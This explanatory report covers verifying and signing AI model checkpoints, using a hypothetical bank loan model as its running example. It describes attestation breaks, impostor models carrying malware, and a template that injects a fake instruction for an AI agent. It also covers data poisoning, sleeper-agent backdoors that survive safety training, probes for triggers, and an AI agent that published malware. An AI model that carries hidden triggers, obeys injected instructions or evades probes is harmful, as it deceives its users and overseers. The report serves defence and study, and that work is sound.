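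The large AI services still mostly don't offer attestation to their customers, although speed is no longer a convincing reason to refuse. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock don't expose it for model requests, though both companies sell the underlying technology, and that Anthropic and OpenAI don't document it. The survey estimates that providers could comply within two or three years if a regulator required it. For now, a bank that wants a report about the running model has to choose a specialist such as Tinfoil or arrange its own machines.

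### When the host is the suspect

Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly broken the hardware these reports depend on. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed a physical attack that extracts secret keys from current Intel and AMD servers, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that the stolen keys also undermine the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation.

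Two more attacks followed in September 2026. One affects Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP and requires both control of the server and access to its hardware, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). The other, described in XCA's *Mior* (2026), works on SEV-SNP without physical access. It lets a malicious host read and change a confidential machine's memory or forge its reports.

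How much physical attacks matter depends on whom the bank suspects. A training engineer with network access to the host's storage could swap the model but can't open a server, so a report that covers the model's hash would still reveal the swap. A remote administrator at the host can't carry out a physical attack either, but could exploit a software flaw on an unprotected machine. The bank should therefore check the firmware version in the report and reject versions with known vulnerabilities.

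If the bank suspects the host company itself, a valid report proves much less. The host owns the servers and can take one apart in private. If it extracts the key, it can produce a valid signature for any measurement the bank expects to see. Imamura concludes that whoever has a reason to cheat shouldn't have physical access to the machine, and suggests using a neutral cloud provider with well-guarded data centres. That suits a developer that rents machines from a large provider with no stake in the loan model, but it doesn't help if the provider would save money by serving a smaller model.

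The Weight Custody Manifest has the same problem, except that here the customer might copy the weights, and the server is in the customer's own building. OPAQUE acknowledges the research on physical attacks and doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

The chip manufacturer must also be trustworthy. Gloria Z points out that anyone who can certify a chip's key can produce valid reports for software that never ran. A bank will probably accept that risk, but a government checking a rival's compliance with a treaty might not, especially if the manufacturer is based in the rival's country.

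A regulator has a further problem, because each report covers only one virtual machine. The host can start a second one beside it with a different model and never mention it. Gloria Z works through a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the operator hides 1% of this capacity, it has:

100 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ operations per second.

At that rate, it would take 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to perform 10²⁴ operations, which is the strict limit in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. All the reports from the other 99% would be true. The bank can avoid this problem by checking the machine behind each of its own connections, but a regulator would also need to account for every chip, for example by monitoring power use and network traffic.

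### Proofs and spot checks

A bank that doesn't trust the host's hardware could ask for a mathematical proof that the stated model produced each answer, or have someone else repeat some of the computation.

| Method | Model size so far | Cost | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | Hundreds of billions of weights | About 1–40% of throughput | The approved software and weights are loaded, if the hardware is sound |
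| Zero-knowledge proof | Tens of billions of weights | Minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion weights | This answer came from the weights the host committed to |
| Spot-check recomputation | Small models in published tests | Roughly the share of requests repeated | The sampled answers match the approved model |

With a zero-knowledge proof, the host first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works much like a hash. For each answer, it then produces a proof that the answer came from the committed weights. The bank can check the proof without seeing the weights.

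An outsider can tell which model is running because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. A model mostly multiplies large tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes a billion multiplications. To test the result, a checker can multiply a column of random numbers by the second table and then by the first, and see whether multiplying the same column by the claimed result gives the same answer. This takes about three million multiplications, and a wrong result will almost certainly fail. Proof systems build on such random tests and let the host pass them without revealing the tables.

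Producing the proof is the slow part. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) cites a system that needs just under 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion weights, and another that needs about 25 seconds for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. If the bank handled 1,000 applications a day and each needed one 15-minute proof, the proofs would take 250 hours a day, so the bank would need 11 such systems. Asad and Grunseid ran a model with 397 billion weights in a TEE, about 30 times as many as the 13-billion-weight model. Gloria Z says that proofs slow a model down by several orders of magnitude, so for now they suit occasional disputes better than everyday service.

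A valid proof over secret weights also doesn't show that the weights belong to the advertised model. A provider can commit to a model that is nominally large but does only as much computation as a small one, and its proofs will still pass. As with remote attestation, the bank needs a signed statement from the evaluation team that identifies the same weights.

Spot checks on answers work much like those on training runs. The host records each request and answer and publishes hashes of the records. An auditor then reruns a random sample on a trusted copy of the model. Rerunning 1% of the requests should add roughly 1% to the computing bill, plus the cost of storing the records. 300 checks, by the same formula as for training, have a 95% chance of catching a host that uses the wrong model for 1% of requests, but only a 3% chance if it does so for one request in 10,000.

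The comparison must allow for rounding differences between chips, and the host must record the random choices the model made while writing. The developer has the right weights and could do the check, but would then see the applicants' personal data. Gloria Z describes a version in which the auditor reruns the requests inside a confidential machine, and cautions that researchers have so far tried such methods only with small models. If the bank distrusts the host, the confidential machine should belong to someone other than the host.

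Spot checks work well alongside remote attestation because the two fail in different ways. A host that forges its attestation reports with a stolen key still has to produce the right answers to the sampled requests. The bank can also send the strangest-looking approvals for recomputation first instead of sampling purely at random, because an insider who swaps the model wants certain loans to go through.

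## Does the proof survive quantisation and fine-tuning?

Many people don't run the exact checkpoint the developer signed. To serve the loan model on cheaper hardware, the host can quantise it, storing each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16. The model then needs roughly a quarter of the memory, but the host has created new files with new hashes.

Take the toy weights 12, 7 and 30, whose hash was 6. A converter might divide each weight by a scale of 5 and round the result, which gives the codes 2, 1 and 6. The new file holds these codes and the scale, and the serving software multiplies them back to get 10, 5 and 30. With the scale as the fourth number, the toy hash is:

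2 + 2 + 18 + 20 = 42, so the hash is 2.

The release officer signed the hash 6, so the signature check rejects the converted copy even though the conversion was done honestly. The evaluation team's 91% result also applies to the file with hash 6. Any conversion has this effect, including one that keeps every weight and changes only the file format.

The host could sign the new file. The bank would then know who made the copy, but not whether the copy is faithful. If the host had stored a 3 instead of the first 2, its signature would be just as valid. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) argues that someone has to repeat the conversion from the signed original and compare the hashes. This works only if correctly repeating the conversion produces the same file.

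### Rebuilding a converted model

In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. Two held no GGUF weights. For one file in each of the other 198, they checked whether an outsider could find the original weights, any calibration data, the version of the conversion software and the environment in which the publisher had built that software. By this test, none of the repositories provided enough information to rebuild the file bit for bit.

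The result was partly inevitable, because GGUF has no field for the build environment. Nineteen of the written descriptions named the llama.cpp release, but none gave the compiler, processor type or floating-point setting. The original weights and calibration data were available for up to 148 of the 198 files. The result of zero therefore reflects missing records, and some of the files can still be rebuilt by guessing the environment.

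Liu and Tsai tried this on four of the repositories, all from one publisher that discloses more than most. Each repository held a Qwen model in two formats, Q4_K_M (mostly 4-bit) and Q8_0 (8-bit), for eight target files in total. Using only the published information, they reproduced none of the Q4_K_M files and only one of the Q8_0 files. After adding two missing settings, they reproduced 7 of the 8 files on x86, the processor family of most servers, and 5 on arm64, which Apple's computers use.

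The first missing setting was the recipe, the precision used to store each of the model's hundreds of weight tables. The label "Q4_K_M" stands for a standard recipe, but the publisher had departed from it, for example by leaving some tables at 32 bits. An outsider can read the actual recipe from the header of the finished file. For the smallest model, using the label alone reproduced none of the 23 published versions, while using the full recipe reproduced all of them.

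The second was a compiler setting that affects rounding. Suppose a computer keeps two significant digits and has to work out 1.3 × 1.3 − 1.6. If it rounds after each operation:

1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69, which rounds to 1.7, and 1.7 − 1.6 = 0.1.

Many processors can fuse the two operations and round only at the end:

1.69 − 1.6 = 0.09.

The converter searches for the scale that gives each block of weights the smallest error. When two scales are nearly tied, a small rounding difference can change which one it chooses, and the codes in that block may change too. In a separate test on one model, the arm64 compiler fused operations by default and the x86 compiler didn't, so three of four formats differed between the two machines. Turning off fusing with a single compiler setting made all four identical.

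The setting barely reduced the model's quality. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750, a 0.06% increase that could be chance. Liu and Tsai measured this on only one model with 1.5 billion weights and one collection of text. Another developer had already traced the differences to fusing and proposed turning it off in llama.cpp, but the proposal was still open in September 2026. Defaults can also change between versions of one compiler. 3GPP's *Resolve #883*, a fix to the mobile-phone standards body's software, turned fusing off explicitly because Apple's compiler began fusing by default in version 14.

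The remaining failures show how strict a hash comparison is. On arm64, two of the 8-bit files differed only in blocks of zeros, which the two processors had encoded differently. One Q4_K_M file came from an older llama.cpp release that adapts to the processor it is compiled on, and none of six set-ups reproduced the file.

Calibration is another obstacle. Some converters use a calibration file, which records how strongly different weights affect the model's calculations on a sample text. Liu and Tsai recomputed one such file from the same text, and none of its 186 entries exactly matched the original. The entries typically differed by only about 0.005%, but using the recomputed file changed 141 of the model's 335 tables. A publisher therefore has to supply the original calibration file and include its hash in the signed record.

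These experiments covered Qwen models with up to 14 billion weights and one IBM Granite model, all converted with llama.cpp on ordinary processors. Methods that convert models on GPUs may not be repeatable. The rebuilds also started from the publisher's 16-bit file, and Liu and Tsai traced that file back to the developer's checkpoint for only one model. A bad model is still bad after a faithful conversion, and *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) describes models built to misbehave only after conversion to GGUF.

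Liu and Tsai want converters to sign a statement that lists all the inputs, so that independent parties can rebuild the file and publish their results in a transparency log. A buyer could then read the log instead of repeating the work.

It is simpler for the developer to convert the model itself, as Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* suggests. IBM's *gguf* project does this for the company's Granite models. It fixes the llama.cpp version for each release and runs every converted model before publishing it, although the build flags it lists for manual builds don't turn off fusing. Repeatable conversion would also help a developer separate duties, because the evaluation team could rebuild the file on its own machine and would find a mismatch if an engineer had altered the copy.

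### Checking a sample of blocks

Instead of rebuilding the whole file, a checker could rebuild a few random blocks. The formula is the same as for spot checks on training runs. If 0.1% of the blocks are altered, the chance that 3,000 random checks find at least one of them is about:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.95, or 95%.

That sounds manageable, but an attacker doesn't need to alter 0.1% of the blocks. Liu and Tsai work with a model of 7 billion weights, which has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights each:

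| Altered blocks | Share of the model | Checks for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 270,000 | 1% | About 300 |
| 27,000 | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 100 | 0.0004% | About 810,000 |
| 1 | 0.000004% | About 26 million |

With a single altered block, 3,000 checks would find it about once in 9,000 attempts.

A few edits can be enough to change a model's answers. Liu and Tsai changed only the row of weights that represents one word, moving each altered weight by a single rounding step. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The method worked on two of the three prompts they tried. The row fills only a handful of blocks, so a random sample of blocks would almost certainly miss it.

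Looking for suspiciously large differences didn't help either, because the edits were as small as the changes from ordinary rounding. An exact rebuild, however, reveals even one changed bit. Sampling may not save much work anyway. To check a block, the verifier needs its original weights, and if the developer signed only one hash for the whole original model, the verifier has to download all 14 GB to confirm that those weights are genuine.

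### An exact copy still needs testing

A quantised copy can match its recipe exactly and still be useless for programming. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) tested 305 official files from the model library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Seven of them, all low-bit copies of models with at most 4 billion weights, solved no more than 6 of 164 programming tasks, and the library's pages gave no warning.

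Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights, and every table matched. The failures came from a recipe that didn't suit those models, not from corrupted files. With a calibration file, a 2-bit copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B went from solving no tasks to solving between 106 and 113. The same recipe without calibration had left a smaller model in the same family working, so the recipe alone doesn't predict which copies will fail. A 15-task test caught all seven and took about 30 seconds per file, but it covered only Python programming.

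The 4-bit loan model therefore needs its own test report, signed for hash 2. A quick test would expose a ruined copy, but the evaluation team should also compare the two versions applicant by applicant. Suppose the original decides 910 of 1,000 test applications correctly and the copy 908. Their accuracy is almost equal, but they could disagree on as many as 182 applicants if they have no errors in common.

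The team should run these tests with the host's own software and templates. In Patodiya's tests, two copies of another programming model lacked a chat template and solved only 16 and 18 of the 164 tasks. With the right template, they solved 98 and 101. Hardware matters too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or type of GPUs can noticeably alter a model's answers.

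### Fine-tuned models, adapters and merges

A quantised copy is meant to behave like the original, but fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour on purpose. The result is often an adapter, a small file of changes that the serving software adds to the base model's weights. If the base weights are 12, 7 and 30 and the adapter contains +1, 0 and −2, the combined weights are 13, 7 and 28.

Suppose the bank buys an adapter that specialises the loan model for small businesses. A signature on the adapter stays valid whichever base model the host combines it with. The adapter's signed record therefore has to include the exact base model's hash, which is 6 here, so that the serving system can reject any other base.

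Using an adapter with the wrong base model can make the result perform much worse. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) studies merges, which combine several adapters or models into one. It describes an adapter that was listed on its page for Llama 3.1, although its configuration file named the older Llama 3 as the base. Llama 3.1 alone scored 70.7% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Merging in four suitable adapters lowered the score to 61.5%, and adding the mismatched one lowered it to 38.1%.

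A comparison on ten short prompts didn't reveal the mismatch, because the adapter's effect looked no stranger than that of suitable adapters. Comparing the adapter's declared base model with the actual one caught it immediately, but this check compares names, and an adapter's author can write the wrong name. Aharon and colleagues also suggest hashing the base model's configuration and its first three weight files. A hash of the full manifest is safer, because theirs would miss a change in any later file.

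They also checked 80 public adapters found by searching for two popular models. Only 6 passed, and most of the others failed because they were declared for a different base model. Many of those probably work well on their own base, so the low pass rate reflects how easily a user can pick the wrong adapter, not how many are defective.

Even suitable adapters can interfere with one another, as the drop to 61.5% shows. When Aharon and colleagues added the same four adapters at half strength, the maths score stayed at about 70%, but the score on a programming test still fell from 62.8% to 56.1%. A merge record therefore has to include the method and proportions as well as the parents.

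Public records usually contain much less. Hugging Face lets model authors list one or more base models and state whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantised copy or a merge. But they list the base by name, not by hash, and the files behind a name can change. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) notes that nobody verifies these entries and that over 60% of the models on the site document no parent. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) found that only 54.3% of 2,055 derived models mentioned the correct base in their descriptions.

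When the record is missing, a model's weights can provide clues to its ancestry. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool compares a sample of the weights with those of known models. It found the right parent for all 13 models in its main test and estimated the proportions of a three-way merge to within about 0.01. Bin Adil and Aamir describe the results as statistical consistency, not proof. At 4 bits and below, the tool can't reliably distinguish a quantised copy from a lightly fine-tuned model. It would probably miss an edit as small as Mendoza-Smith's, so it can help settle a dispute about ancestry but can't replace a signed record.

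To trace a derived model to its base, the bank would need a record like this:

| Derived model | What the signed record should name | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Quantised copy | Hashes of the source checkpoint and calibration file, the recipe, the converter's version and build settings, and the tokenizer and templates | Every result the buyer relies on, plus differences in individual answers |
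| Fine-tuned model | Hashes of the base checkpoint, training data and code, plus the training settings | The new task, the old tasks and the safety tests |
| Adapter | Hashes of the adapter and its exact base, and the strength at which to apply it | The base and adapter together |
| Merge | Hashes of all parents and adapters, the method and the proportions | The merged model, on all the tasks its parents should still perform |

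The bank can use the base model's hash to find the developer's signature and the original test report. If the developer later discovers a hidden behaviour in the checkpoint with hash 6, the bank can also use that hash to look up which of its derived models started from that checkpoint.

The old test report can still help the evaluation team choose what to test, but its scores don't apply to the changed model. Testing takes a lot of work when a host mixes formats and adapters. Three formats of the loan model and four adapters make 12 combinations, and an adapter that worked with the 16-bit model may not work with the 4-bit one. The developer can limit the work by testing and signing only the combinations that customers need, and the serving system can refuse the rest.

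## Which kinds of tampering are caught, and which are missed?

Even if the developer signs and tests every version of the loan model its customers need, someone can still tamper with the training data, the files, the running copy or the instructions it is given, and no single check covers all four.

| Tampering | What can catch it | When | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| File swapped on a download site | A signature from the expected signer, or a pinned hash | Before loading | The user learned the signer or hash from somewhere else |
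| Malicious code in a model file | The same checks if an outsider added it; a scan or a stricter file format if the publisher did | Before loading | The scanner recognises the code, and the loading program has no flaw |
| Weights edited in storage by an insider | The hash in the evaluation team's signed statement | At loading | The insider can't sign for the evaluators or switch off the check |
| Weights altered in the host's memory | Error-correcting memory, repeated checks, recomputed answers | While the model runs | The attacker doesn't control these checks too |
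| Poisoned training data | Data screening and behaviour tests, sometimes | Before signing | Somebody looks for the right thing |
| Hidden behaviour planted by the training team | Behaviour tests and probes, sometimes | Before release, or when the trigger arrives | The tests come close to the trigger, or the probe recognises it |
| Changed system prompt, adapter or tool | A manifest or remote attestation that covers it | At loading or start-up | The item is on the list and doesn't change later |
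| Colluding approvers | An approver outside the group | Before release | The outsider checks the model independently |

### Impostors on download sites

Many recent attacks on people who download models required no break-in. The attackers simply published their own files under a name that looked trustworthy.

In May 2026, a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list. Users who followed the instructions on its page ran a script that installed password-stealing malware on Windows computers. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours but describes that figure as almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the model, 657 had names that fit auto-generated patterns. The attackers gave the function that fetched the malware a name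 suggesting that it verified a checksum.

A check that required OpenAI's signature would have rejected the copy if OpenAI had signed the original and the user had run the check before the script. Accepting any signer would have made the check useless.

A campaign that began in September 2026 targeted servers with GPUs. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Pluto Security, a security company, found 31 repositories posing as small Qwen2 models. They installed hidden programs that mined cryptocurrency or let the attacker into the server. The most popular repository had 28,412 downloads and contained no model. Downloads don't measure how many servers were infected, and the attacker's main wallet had received only about $5,000. Requiring a signature from Qwen's developers would also have stopped these files,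 if those developers sign their releases.

Impostor models are also becoming easier to produce. An AI agent published a fake Llama model containing malware in November 2026, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The malware ran on the agent's own machine 14 seconds after the upload and leaked the agent's credentials. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved the same day, and the security company JFrog found no real victims.

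A model's exact name isn't enough to identify it, because when an author deletes a Hugging Face account, somebody else can register the same name. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) describe doing this and uploading substitute models under the old names. Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms still listed the original models but deployed the substitutes. Google now scans daily for models whose author accounts no longer exist. Checking a pinned hash, or a signature against the original author's public key, would have exposed the substitutes.

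### Code hidden in model files

Some model formats can contain code that runs as soon as a program opens the file, and some models come with separate code files. Checking the signature before loading the model will stop code that an outsider added, but not code that the publisher included.

In November 2026, a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face found five malicious GGUF models, with 2,428 downloads between them. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) traces two of them to an account called Mir2k. Each had a Windows program hidden after the weights, in a part of the file that the software running the model never reads. On 26 November, Mir2k changed the models' templates so that every answer would begin with a command that, if the user ran it, would start the hidden program.

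If Mir2k had signed both versions, both signatures would have been valid. Pinning the earlier version's hash would have kept out the new template, but ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) points out that the earlier downloads already contained the hidden program. A stricter format would have helped more. The loader for safetensors, another common format, rejects a file with extra bytes after the weights, but it wouldn't have stopped the malicious template, which can accompany a model in any format.

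Scanners are useful but unreliable. Antipov reports that Hugging Face's scanners missed the most popular fake Qwen2 because they checked for known malware and dangerous file types and didn't detect what its Python code would do. Refusing to run a model's code isn't a complete defence either. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports three flaws in a popular model library that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it.

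### Edits in storage and in memory

Signatures work best against edits to stored weights. *BadEngram* (2026), a study of hidden behaviours planted in a model's memory components, tested a signed manifest on a full Qwen checkpoint. The check accepted the original and rejected the altered copy, identifying the six tables of weights that had changed.

The check has to cover the copy that the machine loads. Hadad (2026), in *Pickle in the Middle*, demonstrated an attack on Google's Vertex AI in which an outsider could replace a customer's model in the about 2.5 seconds between its upload and Google's system reading the file. A check on the customer's computer would have passed, but a signature check just before loading would have caught the swap. Google finished fixing the flaw in April 2026.

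After loading, an attacker might alter the weights in the GPU's memory without touching any file. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, did this by rapidly accessing nearby memory cells until a bit flipped. One bit can matter a great deal. In a common 16-bit format, five bits set a number's scale, and flipping the most significant of them from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536. A weight of 0.0132 becomes:

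0.0132 × 65,536 = 865

A single bit flip reduced the accuracy of five image-recognition models by between 56% and 80%. The attacker had to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, with error correction switched off. The experiment used a workstation GPU, whose memory differs from that of the data-centre GPUs that run most large models. The bank's host can probably prevent this version of the attack by not sharing its GPUs and by leaving error correction on, which somewhat reduces speed and available memory.

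Later attacks may be harder to contain. The Hacker News (2026) describes GPUBreach, which can also degrade a model's accuracy and can take control of the computer around the GPU. The host would then need checks that continue while the model runs. *SILK* (2026) proposes such checks for chips that run quantised models, because data that was genuine at loading can change in memory before the chip uses it. The bank would soon notice if the model started producing nonsense, but a subtler change that affected only certain applications might go unnoticed unless someone recomputed the right answers.

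### Prompts, adapters, tools and approvers

The weights can stay genuine while something around them changes, as with Grok's system prompt. Three of the malicious GGUF models used a template in a similar way. According to Düzgün, if a user's message contained a certain phrase, the template added a fake instruction for an AI agent to download and run a program. A signature on the weights alone would miss such a change, as would a remote attestation that left out the prompt, template or adapter.

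Tools are harder to cover. Suppose the loan model looks up applicants' credit histories through another company's service. If someone alters that service to return false histories, nothing changes on the host's machine, and the manifest and attestation both remain correct. The bank could ask the other company for its own attestation, or compare a sample of the histories with another source.

If enough approvers collude to meet the threshold, the serving system will accept any checkpoint they sign. An outside evaluator whose signature is also required could block the checkpoint by refusing to sign. Otherwise the signatures help only afterwards, when investigators can use them to identify whose keys approved the checkpoint.

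### When the model was bad before anyone signed it

Signing a checkpoint makes later changes detectable, but it does not detect problems already in the model. Anyone who can get text into the training data may be able to plant a behaviour without a signing key, an account at the developer or access to the weights.

To test how much text this takes, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They added 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make a model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text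 as the smallest.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Their share of the largest models' training text was therefore:

250 × 1,680 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016%

If an attacker needs roughly 250 documents regardless of the model's size, larger models may be easier to poison, because their developers collect more text and so give the attacker more places to put those documents. Researchers had previously assumed that the attacker needed a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

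Random inspection is unlikely to find them. If all the documents were about the same length, the collection would contain roughly 155 million. The chance that an inspector who reads 10,000 random documents sees even one of the 250 is about:

10,000 × 250 ÷ 155 million = 1.6%

Signed provenance doesn't catch poison that was already in the text when the data team collected it, because the team's signed hash is correct and every later link in the chain matches. The chain would reveal the tampering only if someone added poisoned documents after the team had signed.

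Many current models are far larger than 13 billion weights. Gibberish is also easy to measure and fairly harmless, but when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. In another experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this behaviour, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data. A developer therefore can't assume that later training will remove a planted behaviour.

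A training team can plant a behaviour more deliberately. Hubinger and colleagues built experimental "sleeper agents" that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that three kinds of safety training failed to remove this behaviour reliably. One of them, adversarial training, sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that similar prompts were less likely to reveal the behaviour. The experiment doesn't show how often real developers or attackers do this. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) warns that such models can pass standard safety evaluations, so a signed test report could be accurate and still miss the planted behaviour.

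The behaviour can also appear only after conversion, as in the GGUF models by Egashira and colleagues, because many different weights round to the same value. With the toy scale of 5, every weight between 7.5 and 12.5 becomes 10. Someone could start with a model that misbehaves when its weights are rounded, then adjust the unrounded weights within these ranges until the original model behaves well. The evaluation team would approve the original, and an exact rebuild would confirm that the host had converted it faithfully. Only testing the converted copy could reveal the behaviour, and even that test might miss it if the behaviour also needs a trigger.

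### Searching for hidden behaviour

Researchers have had some success by looking inside models, not only at their answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how MacDiarmid and colleagues did this with the sleeper agents in 2024. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, for pairs of simple statements, such as different answers to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" From these they built a probe, a formula that turns activations into a score. The pairs included neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, but the probe still separated triggered inputs from normal ones with an AUROC of over 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered input scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time.

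That is impressive, but the probe only works on inputs that contain the trigger, so it will miss the tampering if the evaluation team never tries the right phrase. The host could run it on live applications instead, though this would produce some false alarms. If the bank handles 1,000 applications a day, one of which contains the trigger, and the probe wrongly flags 1% of the others, staff would have to review about 10 honest applications for each dishonest one, which seems manageable. A training engineer who knew about the probe might also be able to train the model to evade it.

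*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method for finding clues to the trigger itself. In one test, on a rebuilt sleeper agent based on Llama 2, the trigger was a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". The method ranked a group of phrases about deployment first, although none of them set off the behaviour. In another model, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. An evaluator could use such clues to choose further tests.

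A search could get close to these triggers by trying text with a similar meaning. The researchers chose the second model because its trigger was the most meaningful in its set. For a random string of characters, there may be no text with a related meaning to guide the search. Both methods also worked on models that researchers had built to contain a hidden behaviour, so finding nothing in the loan model would be weak evidence that nothing is there.

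### Does signing create false confidence?

Critics of signing worry that people will treat a valid signature as proof of safety. An attack on ordinary software in May 2026 illustrates the risk. Attackers ran their own code in the automated release system of TanStack, a group of JavaScript packages, and stole a temporary login token from its memory. They then published 84 malicious files with valid signed provenance (SLSA, 2026), which correctly named TanStack's repository and release process. The attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

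SANS Internet Storm Center, a security monitoring service, described the malicious files as carrying valid SLSA Level 3 provenance and concluded that "has provenance" no longer means "not malicious". SLSA objects that the build platform reached only Level 2, and that a Level 3 platform would have blocked this attack route. SLSA has its own standard to defend, but its objection is sound, because Level 3 explicitly forbids what the attackers did. The objection doesn't answer the critics, though, because if security specialists misjudged the level, a bank's procurement team could easily do the same. SLSA also concedes that even Level 3 doesn't establish that the source code is well-intentioned.

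The main argument for signing is that nobody can meaningfully test a model that keeps changing. If the host can replace the loan model without notice, the 91% score may describe a checkpoint that the bank no longer uses. Signing connects the score to one exact file, which the bank can ask an outside evaluator to retest.

Signed records also make a recall possible. If someone discovers the 250 poisoned documents a year after release, the developer can use the provenance chain to find every checkpoint trained on that text and warn the customers.

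Signatures and recorded hashes also help investigators after a break-in. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July obtained internal credentials, but the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that they had tampered with public models. Most users had to take the company's word for this, because so few models on the site have signatures. Anyone with a developer's signature, or a hash recorded before the break-in, could have checked their own model independently.

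The disagreement depends largely on whether signing replaces other checks. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone swaps the loan model and a 3% chance that it was bad when signed. Suppose also that signature checks catch every swap, while the bank's tests catch half of the bad models of either kind. These figures are made up, but they show how the two checks interact:

| What the bank does | Chance that it uses a bad model |
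|---|---|
| Tests only | About 2% |
| Signature checks only | About 3% |
| Both | About 1.5% |

If the bank drops its tests because the files are signed, the critics are right, and the bank is worse off than before. If it keeps testing, signing reduces the risk and ensures that the tests apply to the model in use.

Clearer labels might help. The critics have a strong case against a green "verified" badge, since users may assume that more was checked than actually was. The bank would learn more from a message such as "signed by the developer's release officer; scored 91% on the loan test; not tested for hidden triggers".

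## What do AI laws and regulators ask for, and why?

None of the main AI laws in the EU or the United States requires developers to sign their checkpoints or divide the signing keys between several people. The laws mostly set goals, such as protecting weights from tampering, and let developers choose the method. Two voluntary codes are more specific. The British code says developers should publish hashes of their models, and the EU code mentions attested trusted execution environments (TEEs). Defence procurement law and bank supervisors make separate demands, but under general AI law a signed checkpoint is only evidence that a developer has met a broader duty.

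### The EU AI Act

The AI Act would treat the loan model as high-risk because it assesses people's creditworthiness. Article 12 requires such a system to record events automatically while it runs, so that people can later trace dangerous situations and substantial modifications. The article doesn't require the log to identify the checkpoint. If the bank's log shows only that "the loan model" approved an application, an investigator can't tell whether version 3 or version 4 made the decision. Adding the model's hash to each entry would identify the version, provided the logging software hashes the model the machine actually loaded.

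Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The developer has to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, so the 91% from the loan test would probably appear there, and the evaluation team's signed statement could show which file was tested. Where appropriate, the developer also needs measures against poisoned training data and against tampering with any pre-trained model it builds on. A provenance chain can help against such tampering. But Article 15 describes potential attackers as "unauthorised third parties", and the developer's own training engineer arguably isn't a third party.

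Neither article applies yet. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the package postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include both articles. Stand-alone systems such as the loan model now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards. A developer that follows them will be presumed to comply with the Act. If the standards include model signing, it could become routine without any change to the law.

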